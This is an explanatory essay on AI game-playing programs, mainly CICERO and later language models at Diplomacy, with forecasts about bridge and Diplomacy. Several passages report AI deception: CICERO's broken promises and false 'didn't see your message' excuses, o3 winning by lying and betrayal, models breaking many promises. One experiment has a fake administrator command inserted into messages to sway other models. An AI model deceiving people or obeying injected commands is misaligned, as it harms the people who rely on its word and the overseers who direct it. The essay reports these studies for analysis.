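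Networks trained with policy gradients were less exploitable than those trained with the specialised algorithms and beat them in head-to-head matches, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026). The games had up to 30 billion states, counting each history of play separately, about 100,000 times more than earlier studies of exploitability usually handled. Samuel Sokota, Ataraxos's lead developer, thinks the field had overlooked this because nobody had done the engineering needed to compare the algorithms properly.

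Thirty billion states is still tiny next to Stratego, and for larger games the evidence has to come from matches against people. The best example is Generals.io, a game of expanding territory in which each player sees only the squares close to their own. Straka and colleagues report that a program beat the game's two strongest human players and reached first place on a public ladder of more than 5,000 players.

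*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that the agent took two attempts to build. The first version learned to imitate 16,320 games by strong players, which put it at about 150th on the ladder. Self-play then took it into the top 100, but it got stuck in an extremely aggressive style that good defenders could beat. The second attempt fixed this by adding rewards for holding land, armies and castles, and by having the program practice against a small pool of its earlier versions.

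The second version dropped the human games, the extra rewards and the pool, and relied on a standard policy gradient method called PPO. PPO has its own form of damping, which removes the incentive to change a move's probability by more than a set percentage in one update. If the limit is 20%, a move that the network plays 30% of the time gets no further reinforcement in that update once its probability passes 36%. This keeps each new policy close to the last one, much as the game-theoretic algorithms do, and may explain why PPO works with hidden information even though it wasn't designed for it.

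The second version also had a simulator that ran 10,000 times faster, and it trained on 260 billion steps of play. Its success shows that the additions were unnecessary with enough training. Because it trained far more, its success can't show that the simpler method was better in itself.

### Whether this carries over to partners

Zewe reports that the Ataraxos team's system also outperformed top human players in other strategy games with different rules. Stratego, Fog of War chess and the two-player form of Generals.io all set one player against another, but the important cases for bridge are games where players with different information have to work together.

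Hanabi is a cooperative card game of this kind, in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players can give each other only a few short hints, such as which of someone's cards are red. Experienced players agree that a hint can mean more than it says, for example that the newest red card is safe to play. Two copies of a program can develop such a code through self-play and score very well with it, but a human partner who took the hint literally would play the wrong card.

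Dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, is closer to bridge because it also has opponents. Two players with separate hands team up against a third and can inform each other only through the cards they play. But the game has no long auction, and no rule requires the pair to explain a private code to the other side. A program could therefore be superhuman at dou dizhu alongside a copy of itself without having learned to handle a long auction or explain its code to opponents.

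MIT News attributes to Farina the remark that Stratego was possibly the only classical game at which major efforts had failed to produce a superhuman program. Bridge is the reason to doubt this, since no program has been shown to consistently beat the best players at the full game. Sokota and colleagues make a narrower claim, about games that had justified training costs in the millions of dollars, and bridge may fall outside it only because nobody is known to have spent that much. Damped learning and search over sampled hands would both suit a bridge program, but they would not by themselves give it a bidding code that a human partner could use. The strongest published bidding network still had to start by copying such a code.

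## CICERO at Diplomacy, 2022

### Forecasts before November 2022

Noam Brown, the poker researcher who objected to the claims about NooK's bridge play, started work on Diplomacy at Meta in 2019 and expected success to take a decade. Three years later, in November 2022, Meta announced that its program CICERO had reached human-level play in full-press Diplomacy, the version with private talks. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news article from that month, reports Brown's expectation and quotes him saying that an AI that negotiated and built trust had "seemed like science fiction".

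Brown recalled this after proving himself wrong, and he didn't define success. Meta AI (2022) called Diplomacy a "near-impossible grand challenge" in its announcement. That description calls for the same caution as DeepMind's similar remark about Stratego.

Statements from before the result are better evidence. An interviewer asked Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had worked on the silent, no-press version of the game, how close AI was to playing with natural-language negotiation. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2021), he answered that programs first needed progress in understanding other players' minds and in communicating goals and plans, and added that "these are early days". *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from the day of Meta's announcement, dates the remark to February 2021, 21 months before CICERO. Bachrach named no year, so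 he was not strictly wrong, but he doesn't seem to have expected the result so soon.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the clearest dated forecast. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Under 2025 he wrote that AIs "can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts". In the story, developers build a giant model trained on text and images into a larger system, which they train partly through games against huge numbers of people on a new Diplomacy website. He offered the story as the most plausible future he could describe in detail and expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

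CICERO arrived about three years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Diplomacy among the few things he got wrong. He later commented that it had happened faster than he expected, "though in a less generalizeable way". In his story, the Diplomacy technology led to general AI assistants in 2026, but Meta's system could play only one game. In an interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he called this part of the story "totally wrong" because developers had built useful AI agents by training models on mathematics, coding and web research.

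The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about Diplomacy on 13 July 2022, four months before CICERO's announcement. The question, *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), requires more than human-level play, so CICERO did not resolve it. Metaculus has shown median forecasts of November 2025 and November 2026 at different times. The dates of those forecasts are not given, so they don't show what forecasters expected before CICERO.

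Programs were already good at Diplomacy without negotiation. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press* (2020) describes one that ranked in the top 2% of players in anonymous games on a popular website. Conversation was the remaining obstacle, and most earlier programs that negotiated had avoided ordinary language. They typically exchanged structured proposals for alliances, peace treaties or particular orders, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. DeepMind was still working on a similar approach in December 2022. In its *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, programs negotiate through formal contracts instead of free conversation. The basic version has to keep its agreements, while other versions can break them or punish players who do.

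### What the human games supplied

CICERO learned from 125,261 games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. The orders in those games showed what people tend to do in a given position. Players also exchanged messages in 40,408 of the games, about 12.9 million in total, or roughly 320 per game. These messages showed how people discuss the position and how their orders relate to what they have said.

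To produce CICERO's messages, the researchers took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on the Diplomacy messages. The model had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OPT-175B, another Meta model, had about 65 times as many. The model learned to predict each message from the sender's earlier conversations, the position, the recent orders and a rating of the sender from 1 to 5. During real games the researchers always set the rating to 5, so that the model would imitate roughly the top fifth of players.

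Imitation worked worst at the start of a game, when there was no earlier conversation to set the tone. The researchers asked Diplomacy experts to write good opening messages and inserted two of them, chosen at random, into the history the model saw. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages the model wrote with these examples 73% of the time.

CICERO also tended to overuse "he" for other players, a pattern it learned from the human games. Of the common pronouns the researchers counted in those games' messages, 75% were masculine and 1% feminine.

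### Why self-play was not enough

Ataraxos became the best Stratego player in the world without training on human games. The same approach fails in Diplomacy because a player needs human allies.

Two copies of a program that learned to talk only by playing each other might use the word "Belgium" to mean Norway. This would work between the copies, but a human ally would send a fleet to the wrong place. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which programs did well at their tasks but invented language that people could not interpret. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because the program already does well with its own copies.

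The same thing can happen without words. Two copies might learn that an army on the border is harmless, while a person would take it as a sign of an attack and prepare for war.

CICERO's developers used self-play, but they penalised play that strayed too far from what people do. They also left out the conversations, which would have taken an enormous amount of computation to simulate. They could do this because the players' agreements affect their orders. If France and England have agreed on an attack, France's support order and England's attack order tend to appear together. A model that learns the seven players' orders jointly picks up these combinations without access to the messages, whereas seven separate models would miss them. One product of the self-play was a value function, which estimates how well each player is likely to do from a given position.

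### Predicting and planning with piKL

During a turn, CICERO predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations, improves the predictions by planning, and chooses intended orders for itself and for the player it is talking to. It then writes several possible messages that fit those orders and filters out the bad ones. It recalculates the intended orders every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it submits its own latest orders.

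The first prediction comes from imitation, which is easy to exploit on its own. In Meta AI's example, a player writes that they are glad CICERO has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the human games, players send such messages only when the two of them have really made an agreement. A program that only imitates may therefore move out of Paris, even if it agreed to nothing and the move is a terrible mistake.

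The planning method, piKL, corrects the prediction by assuming that players also care about their own interests. It treats each player as trying to maximise

u(π) − λ × D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected value, and τ is the human-like policy that imitation predicts, which the researchers call the anchor. D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from τ, and λ determines how much that distance costs. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy is

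π(a) = τ(a) × e<sup>Q(a)/λ</sup> / Z

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose CICERO is playing as France, and England has promised to withdraw a fleet. Judging by the human games, a player in England's position who has had this conversation keeps the promise with probability 0.7 and attacks with probability 0.3. Withdrawing is worth 0.2 to England and attacking is worth 0.4.

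If λ is 0.1, the two weights are 0.7 × e<sup>2</sup>, or about 5.2, and 0.3 × e<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.4. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.24 for withdrawing and 0.76 for attacking, so CICERO should expect England to break the promise. If λ is 1, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34, close to the original 0.7 and 0.3. λ is small for a calculating opponent and large for one who behaves much as people usually do after such a conversation.

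CICERO also deals with lies this way. Its planner estimates what people usually do after a given message and whether this player would gain by doing something else, without explicitly deciding whether the message is honest.

The formula has the same form as Ataraxos's damped update, but it keeps the policy close to human play instead of to the program's own earlier policy. Unlike DeepNash's reference policy, CICERO's human anchor stayed fixed throughout self-play because the researchers wanted the program to stay close to human behaviour.

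In a real turn, every player's policy can change, and the value of England's attack depends on what France does. piKL therefore works in rounds. In each round it applies the formula to every player, using its current prediction of the others' policies, and mixes the result into a running average. The tenth result, for example, counts for a tenth of the average when it is added. Bakhtin and colleagues report a proof that this process converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. In practice, CICERO drew λ from a range of values instead of using a single one, which improved its play.

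Private conversations complicate the prediction. If CICERO and Germany are planning to attack England, CICERO must not predict England's orders as if England knew. So it builds the anchor for each rival from the board, recent orders and only its own conversation with that player. The rivals also talk to one another where CICERO can't see, so it samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to combinations that players tend to choose together.

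CICERO then picks its own orders, giving human habits much less weight than when it predicts other players' moves. It chooses the action with the highest value of u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ at only 0.003. If two actions have human-like probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the more usual one gets a bonus of about 0.0025 over the other, and CICERO plays the less usual one if its u(a) is higher by more than that. The anchor therefore often does little more than break ties between CICERO's own options.

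Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a position in which CICERO, as France, is stuck in a fight with England and proposes to end it. If England agrees and asks CICERO to pull back its fleet, CICERO puts the probability of an English retreat at 85%, pulls the fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO puts the probability of an English attack at about 90% and attacks Edinburgh. In a third version, England agrees on condition that CICERO also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

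### Turning a plan into a message

A language model that only imitates Diplomacy players will produce plausible messages that may be unrelated to a good plan. The researchers therefore trained CICERO's language model to write messages that fit an "intent", a set of orders for the sender and the recipient. A planner finds legal, useful orders for the language model to express in its messages.

In one position from the paper, CICERO plays England. It asks France for support if it intends to land an army in Belgium with French help, and offers France support if it intends to help France take Belgium.

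To train the model this way, the researchers had to attach an intent to every message in the human data. They couldn't rely on the orders the two players eventually gave, because the sender might have been lying or changed plans later in the turn. So they trained a second model to predict orders from a conversation, using only turns in which the players seemed truthful. For each message, this model predicted what the two players would have done if the conversation had stopped after that message. On a small test set, the resulting intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

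Diplomacy experts then rated messages that three versions of the language model wrote in 126 situations. The ratings show how much each kind of information helped.

| Version of the model | Fits the position | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the position added | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the position and intent added | 87% | 93% | 37% |

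During play, CICERO's own part of the intent is the set of orders it currently plans to give. For the other player's part, it proposes the orders that are best for CICERO among those the player is reasonably likely to accept. Because its messages are based on the orders it plans to give, they are more honest than a typical player's, at least about its current plans. It can still break a promise if a later message or a new calculation changes its plan, and researchers later disputed how honest it was in practice.

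Honesty can hurt CICERO when its plan is hostile, since it might tell a player which territory it is about to attack. One filter estimates how each possible message would change the other players' behaviour and removes those that would hurt CICERO. When experts compared messages the filter kept with messages it removed, they preferred the kept ones 62% of the time, modestly more than the 50% expected by chance.

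Other filters looked for nonsense and contradictions. A group of 16 classifiers, trained to tell human messages from deliberately corrupted ones, caught 83% of the nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter removed messages that didn't fit the intent. It caught 65% of these but discarded 24% of all messages. Filters like these can easily push a program towards safe replies such as "ok", which avoid mistakes but convey no plans. The researchers report mostly avoiding this, judging by the length of the remaining messages and how often they mentioned specific places and units.

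Some errors got past the filters. Meta AI shows an exchange in which CICERO, playing Austria, asks Italy to move to Venice and then contradicts itself. The design also had limits that no filter could fix. CICERO considered how a conversation would affect the current turn's orders, but not how it would affect the relationship over the rest of the game. The planner could not decide to ask a question, explain a move or reveal useful information, because an intent consisted only of orders.

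### Forty games of blitz

CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game, in 72 hours of play. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game, 21-participant tournament within the league.

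Those scores depend on the league's rules. Each game ended after eight game years unless someone had already won outright, and the players divided the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held, which magnifies a lead. A player with ten of the 34 centres, facing six rivals with four each, would get 51% of the points for 29% of the centres.

"More than double the average human score" also makes CICERO's result sound a little better than it was. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so every point CICERO gained lowered the average of the others. CICERO scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%.

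This is still a large advantage, and luck is unlikely to explain it. If a player's score typically varied by 20 percentage points from game to game, the average over 40 games would have a standard error of about three points. CICERO finished more than 11 points above an equal share.

CICERO played in a "blitz" league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game took less than two hours. A person who wants to talk to all six rivals has less than a minute for each. CICERO can read and answer six conversations without tiring or losing track of who wrote what, although it may still misunderstand them. Short turns also leave people little time to test a suspicious promise or notice that two messages conflict. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes, and expect longer negotiations to be harder for a program.

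The opponents also did not know which player was the program, because nobody told them that CICERO was in their game. The website does tell its users that it takes part in AI research. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and that they expected people who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments with the silent game, some players had tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it. The researchers told everyone afterwards and asked for consent before publishing any conversations.

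No player wrote during a game that they thought they were talking to a machine, though one voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat afterwards. The forum post with the "bare facts" asserts that the other players were convinced in every game that CICERO was human. Their silence doesn't establish that, because players with five minutes to save their position may not have mentioned a suspicion even if they had one.

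Because the league hid usernames during games, opponents also could not apply what they had learned about CICERO in earlier ones. Eighty-two people filled the 240 opponent seats across the 40 games, so the average opponent met CICERO about three times. The league included no test comparable to Pim Niemeijer's 20 games against Ataraxos.

Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that CICERO was "kind of cheating" for this reason. As he remembered it, Meta kept the program anonymous because people who recognised it could have talked it into giving up its resources. Brown and colleagues published a different concern, that players might gang up on the program or favour it, which would have made the test unfair whether or not CICERO was gullible. Kokotajlo's objection holds even if his memory is wrong, because the league did not show how CICERO would do against people who knew it was a program.

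The results support calling CICERO human-level among the players in one anonymous blitz league in 2022, and better than most of them. One regular player still ranked above it, and the league did not test it against the best tournament players. Kokotajlo had forecast play as good as that of human experts. He accepted that CICERO had fulfilled his forecast, though a strict judge could say it had not quite done so. Brown's ten-year forecast is harder to assess because he might have meant anything from a respectable score to beating world champions in full-length games.

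### First reactions

Many of the first reactions were admiring. Bachrach, who had spoken of early days, called the results "spectacular" in the article that USC ICT reprinted. Zhou Yu, who studies dialogue systems at Columbia University, found it very exciting that a program could match people in a game of language and negotiation. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, praised CICERO as ruthless, resilient and patient, but he was also one of the paper's authors. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog post from announcement day, calls CICERO "fabulous work". Its title mentions the blitz speed, which many headlines left out.

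In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Meta AI announces Cicero*, one commenter thought CICERO's play was the kind of result to expect if powerful AI was coming sooner rather than later. Another, who was working in the area, had expected human-level play with natural language to take "another few years".

The second commenter also concluded, less dramatically, that adding language to a game-playing program had turned out not to be much of a challenge. The two readings are compatible. When a success comes earlier than forecast, the timing alone doesn't show whether the technology improved faster than expected or the task was easier than it looked.

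CICERO's design suggests that the task was partly easier than Diplomacy's reputation as a game of lies implied. Deceiving six people over several hours would require a detailed idea of what each of them believed, but CICERO did well while being, in the researchers' words, "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". It proposed moves that were good for both sides and left alliances when its calculations changed. This was enough to beat most of the other players in games against strangers with five-minute turns.

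Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, called the work impressive and important but questioned how much the conversation had contributed. He pointed out that experts had judged about 10% of CICERO's messages inconsistent with its plan or with the position. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," he said. Yu agreed that CICERO sometimes produced non sequiturs.

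The 10% figure probably overstates the problem in real games, because the experts rated messages before the filters removed any. But Gratch's larger question doesn't depend on that figure. Programs already played the silent game very well, so CICERO might have owed most of its score to better orders, with conversation just good enough to keep people from turning on it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise wondered how the best silent program would have done in the same league. The 40 games could not settle this, because CICERO talked in all of them.

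## Diplomacy after CICERO, 2023 to 2026

A similar program's results in games where no player can talk can help show how much CICERO's conversation contributed to its score.

### Diplodocus and the silent game

Meta's researchers had already tried this in January 2022, one of them wrote in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. Their program Diplodocus plays no-press Diplomacy and plans in much the same way as CICERO. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was.

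Two versions of Diplodocus took part, and the "High" version stayed closer to human play during training. The other two programs were BRBot, which had trained against imitations of human players, and DORA, which had learned from self-play alone. The ranks below cover the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

| Participant | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank by rating |
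|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Most active person | 57 | 22% ± 3 | 5 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

An equal share would be 14.3%. Under the same scoring formula, both versions of Diplodocus scored about as well without conversation as CICERO did with it (25.8%). So a program can get a lead of this size without talking, at least when its opponents can't talk either.

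Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. Three experts reviewed the programs' games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. But one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

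DORA's poor result fits the earlier failures of pure self-play at Diplomacy. Starting from human games was not enough to prevent such failures. In games among programs, one that first imitated people and then trained by ordinary self-play averaged 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. The training of Diplodocus, like that of CICERO, penalized departures from human play throughout.

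Players can still communicate in the silent game, through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop CICERO. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centres. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units even when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack on me". A program can therefore win and betray a player's trust through moves alone, so it is hard to separate communication from tactics completely.

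### CICERO against people who knew about it

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of CICERO since 2022, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 full-press games and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO took the remaining places, for a total of 69 places for people and 99 for CICERO. Each turn allowed ten minutes of negotiation, twice as long as in Meta's league. The players knew they would face a program.

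CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 59% of the places and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so CICERO was probably better than these players.

A fairer comparison is the average number of supply centres that people and CICERO held at the end of the game when playing the same power. CICERO did better with all seven powers. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centres for CICERO against 1.0 for people) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Some of these averages are based on few games. People played England only five times, for example. CICERO may also have benefited from having copies of itself at the table, whose moves it could predict well.

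These games partly answer two doubts about the 2022 league. One was that five-minute turns favoured a program that can handle six conversations at once, but CICERO still did well with ten-minute turns. The other was Daniel Kokotajlo's suspicion that people who recognised CICERO could have talked it into giving up its resources. The people in these games knew about CICERO, and it was still hard to persuade. But every game had three to five copies of CICERO, so the people could not simply gang up on it.

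Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify CICERO. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of programs a player caught with the share of the player's accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. However, about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of CICERO. If the F-score was for spotting programs, a player who accused everybody would have scored about 0.8. The final average is therefore weak evidence that people could tell CICERO from a human.

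### What the messages achieved

To measure persuasion, the researchers had to know what players would have done without the conversation. They asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and they recorded CICERO's plans. Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden. The study counts this as successful persuasion by England. If Germany promises to go to Sweden and then does something else, the study counts that as a broken commitment.

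The players exchanged 27,665 messages, too many to check by hand, so the researchers trained a program to extract the moves each message mentioned. They trained it on 8,878 passages from earlier games, for which human annotators had written out the meaning in a standard form called abstract meaning representation. About half of those passages mentioned no move.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
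|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at persuading other people, though both tried in roughly 8% of their messages. The persuasion figures are fairly reliable, since a manual check confirmed about 81% of the successes that the detection program found. The check confirmed only 51% of the broken commitments that the program flagged.

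CICERO's arguments may have been better than its low success rate suggests, because players who suspect they are talking to a program may be less willing to listen, whatever it writes. The method also can't show whether a player changed plans because of a message or for some other reason.

The players also labelled their own messages as true, false or neutral, and marked the messages they received that they thought were lies. They admitted to 273 lies to CICERO and 45 to each other. The paper divides both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, about a sixfold difference. But people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. Dividing each number by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to CICERO between two and three times as often as to each other.

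People marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were poor evidence of lying, since the senders had labelled only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies.

A separate experiment tested more directly whether talking helped CICERO to win. In 180 games, copies of CICERO played all seven powers, but only three of the copies could send messages. In a third of the games these three wrote normally, in another third they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

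None of this made a significant difference. The best form of communication gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The experiment can't rule out an advantage of 0.9 centres, which would matter because the average player has just under five.

The test's main weakness is that CICERO played every side. Copies of one program can predict each other's orders fairly well without talking, and they rarely persuade each other. A person who received random messages from an ally would probably stop trusting them. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a better test, in which people would play against a CICERO that could write only about moves.

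Jonathan May, who co-wrote the paper, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". The evidence mostly supports him. Diplodocus did as well without sending messages, and CICERO beat people while persuading them only half as often as they persuaded each other. But nobody has tested a silent program in a game where the people can talk, so CICERO may still have needed to talk to keep them from uniting against it.

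### Promises, excuses and lies

CICERO's developers described it as largely honest, because it wrote its messages to match the orders it was planning at the time. Critics soon pointed to broken promises. In one recorded game CICERO, playing Austria, told Russia that it would keep its units out of Galicia, a region between them, and then moved an army in.

This was a lie if CICERO was already planning to enter Galicia when it wrote to Russia. If it was planning to stay out and changed its orders after hearing from someone else, it broke a promise it had planned to keep. Russia finds an army on its border in both cases and can't tell which happened.

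CICERO's design makes lies about its current plans uncommon, but the program can change its orders without warning players it has made promises to. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change as deception, since the other player acts on a false belief. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not separate lies from changes of plan among the 53 broken commitments to people, so their results don't show how common each was.

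Zijlstra describes two other habits that the developers' claim leaves out. When CICERO was about to attack a player, its filters rejected every message that would have given the attack away, so it sent nothing. It also went quiet when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for CICERO.

On the next turn, CICERO would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this and kept cooperating, as long as it hadn't used the excuse on them before. Zijlstra thinks CICERO picked up the phrase from human games, where people write such things after a silence.

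The excuse was false, since CICERO had handled the message and chosen its orders anyway. CICERO's messages were linked to its planned orders, but that link didn't make the excuse true because the excuse was about the previous turn. CICERO could make this excuse without planning to deceive, since its language model imitated what people say, and people say this whether or not it is true.

"Largely honest" therefore fairly describes what CICERO wrote about its current orders, and CICERO broke commitments less often than people did. But the phrase is too generous a description of its dealings with other players as a whole.

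### General language models at the table

In 2025 the online publication Every launched AI Diplomacy, an open-source project in which general language models, unlike CICERO, which was built only for Diplomacy, play full-press games against each other. Its makers tested 18 models, according to their summary on Product Hunt. They report that OpenAI's o3 won by lying to and betraying other players, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These observations suggest how the models differ, but they don't show how well any of them would do against people, because all of the opponents were models too.

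Some of the same developers then published a more systematic test. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games ended by 1925. A model earned points for each year it survived and each supply centre it held, plus a bonus for winning early.

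o3 came first with 41.2 points, just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. The scores make sense only if years count from 1900, so surviving to the end was worth 25 points. Larger models generally did better. France is also an easy power to play, as the games among copies of CICERO had confirmed.

Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and without special instructions the models often left units standing still. When the researchers told Devstral-Small in very forceful terms to attack, it won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. A model's result in this test depends heavily on its instructions, so it is a poor measure of the best the model can do.

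The researchers also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, using another language model as the judge. On average, the models broke 35% to 51% of their promises. They most often broke promises to support another player's unit, doing so about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. These rates are not comparable with CICERO's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, not just of promises. Some of the broken promises were probably blunders, since the models had particular trouble writing support orders correctly.

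In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six powers that all considered it an enemy. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played all six. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command inserted into a message changed the other powers' attitudes by more than twice as much as any of these tactics. A person would be unlikely to fall for the fake command, so a model that wins this way has found a weakness in other models and has not learned to negotiate with people.

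Conversation seemed to narrow the gap between the two best models. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in silent games but by only 0.65 when they could talk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its allies made it less likely to take their territory. The 0.65-point gap is well within the range of chance, so the evidence that conversation narrowed o3's lead is only tentative.

*DipLLM* (2025) adapted a language model to the silent game and tested it by putting one copy in each game with six copies of another program. The opposing programs included a version of CICERO. Like the other tests of 2025, this one had no human players. The models in all these tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the stronger models of late 2026 would do.

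### Leading players and the open forecasts

No program appears to have beaten a field of leading players at full-press Diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that CICERO won even against top players, but they don't name the players or say how many took part. Dharna and colleagues call both CICERO and Diplodocus superhuman, which is more than either program's developers claimed.

Some evidence also suggests that a good player can learn to exploit CICERO. The blog post *on the diplomacy ai* analyses a recorded game in which a person playing Russia made two serious early mistakes against CICERO, then recovered partly through luck and partly by learning and exploiting the programs' habits. One game is weak evidence, but no leading player is known to have prepared for CICERO over a long series.

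In April 2026, a small play-money market on Manifold put the chance at 56% that a general-purpose AI model would beat the average score of human players by 2028, across 40 games on webDiplomacy.net (*Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*). Models trained specifically for Diplomacy don't count.

Any score above 14.3% would pass, a threshold much lower than CICERO's result. A model exactly as good as its opponents would have about an even chance of passing, because luck would decide whether it scored above or below average. Organising the 40 games may be harder than reaching the score, and nobody seems to have reported such a series yet.

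The Metaculus question about superhuman play sets a higher standard. In December 2024 its median forecast was 20 November 2025, and by August 2025 it had moved to 26 November 2026. Both dates have now passed. The question was still open in November 2025, when its median was 11 July 2027, as shown beside an old question about Go, Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). It is unclear whether the question has resolved since then, but no known result would clearly justify a yes.

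Over those eleven months the expected date became almost 20 months later, so forecasters thought the event was further away at the end than at the beginning. This doesn't necessarily mean they had become more pessimistic about what AI can do. A program can't be shown to be superhuman until somebody tests it against the best players, and since CICERO people have put far less effort into doing this for Diplomacy than progress in language models would have allowed.

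## Why the order of success surprised people

Most forecasters who named a date expected a champion bridge program too soon and a program that could handle the negotiation in Diplomacy too late. Nobody seems to have published a forecast date for Stratego.

Two of the bridge forecasts came from people not involved with GIB. *New bridge computer will deliver ultimate grand slam* (Arthur, 1996) reported that Alan Bundy, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh University and a keen player, expected a bridge program to be world champion in 20 or 30 years. In 2000 the games researcher Jaap van den Herik and two colleagues forecast that bridge programs would play at "grand master" level in 2010. According to *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides on their work, that level means beating most human players.

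Where the forecast event has not happened, the error in the last column runs to December 2026 and is a minimum.

| Game | Forecast | Predicted year | Result | Standard met | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Mahmood's bet, 1989: no program will beat him | No closing date | He withdrew the offer | None | Cannot be scored |
| Bridge | Bundy, 1996: a program is world champion | 2016 to 2026 | None | Not met | Too early, by ten years from the start of the range and three weeks from its end |
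| Bridge | Martel, 1997: GIB is the best player in the world | About 2003 | None | Not met | At least 23 years too early |
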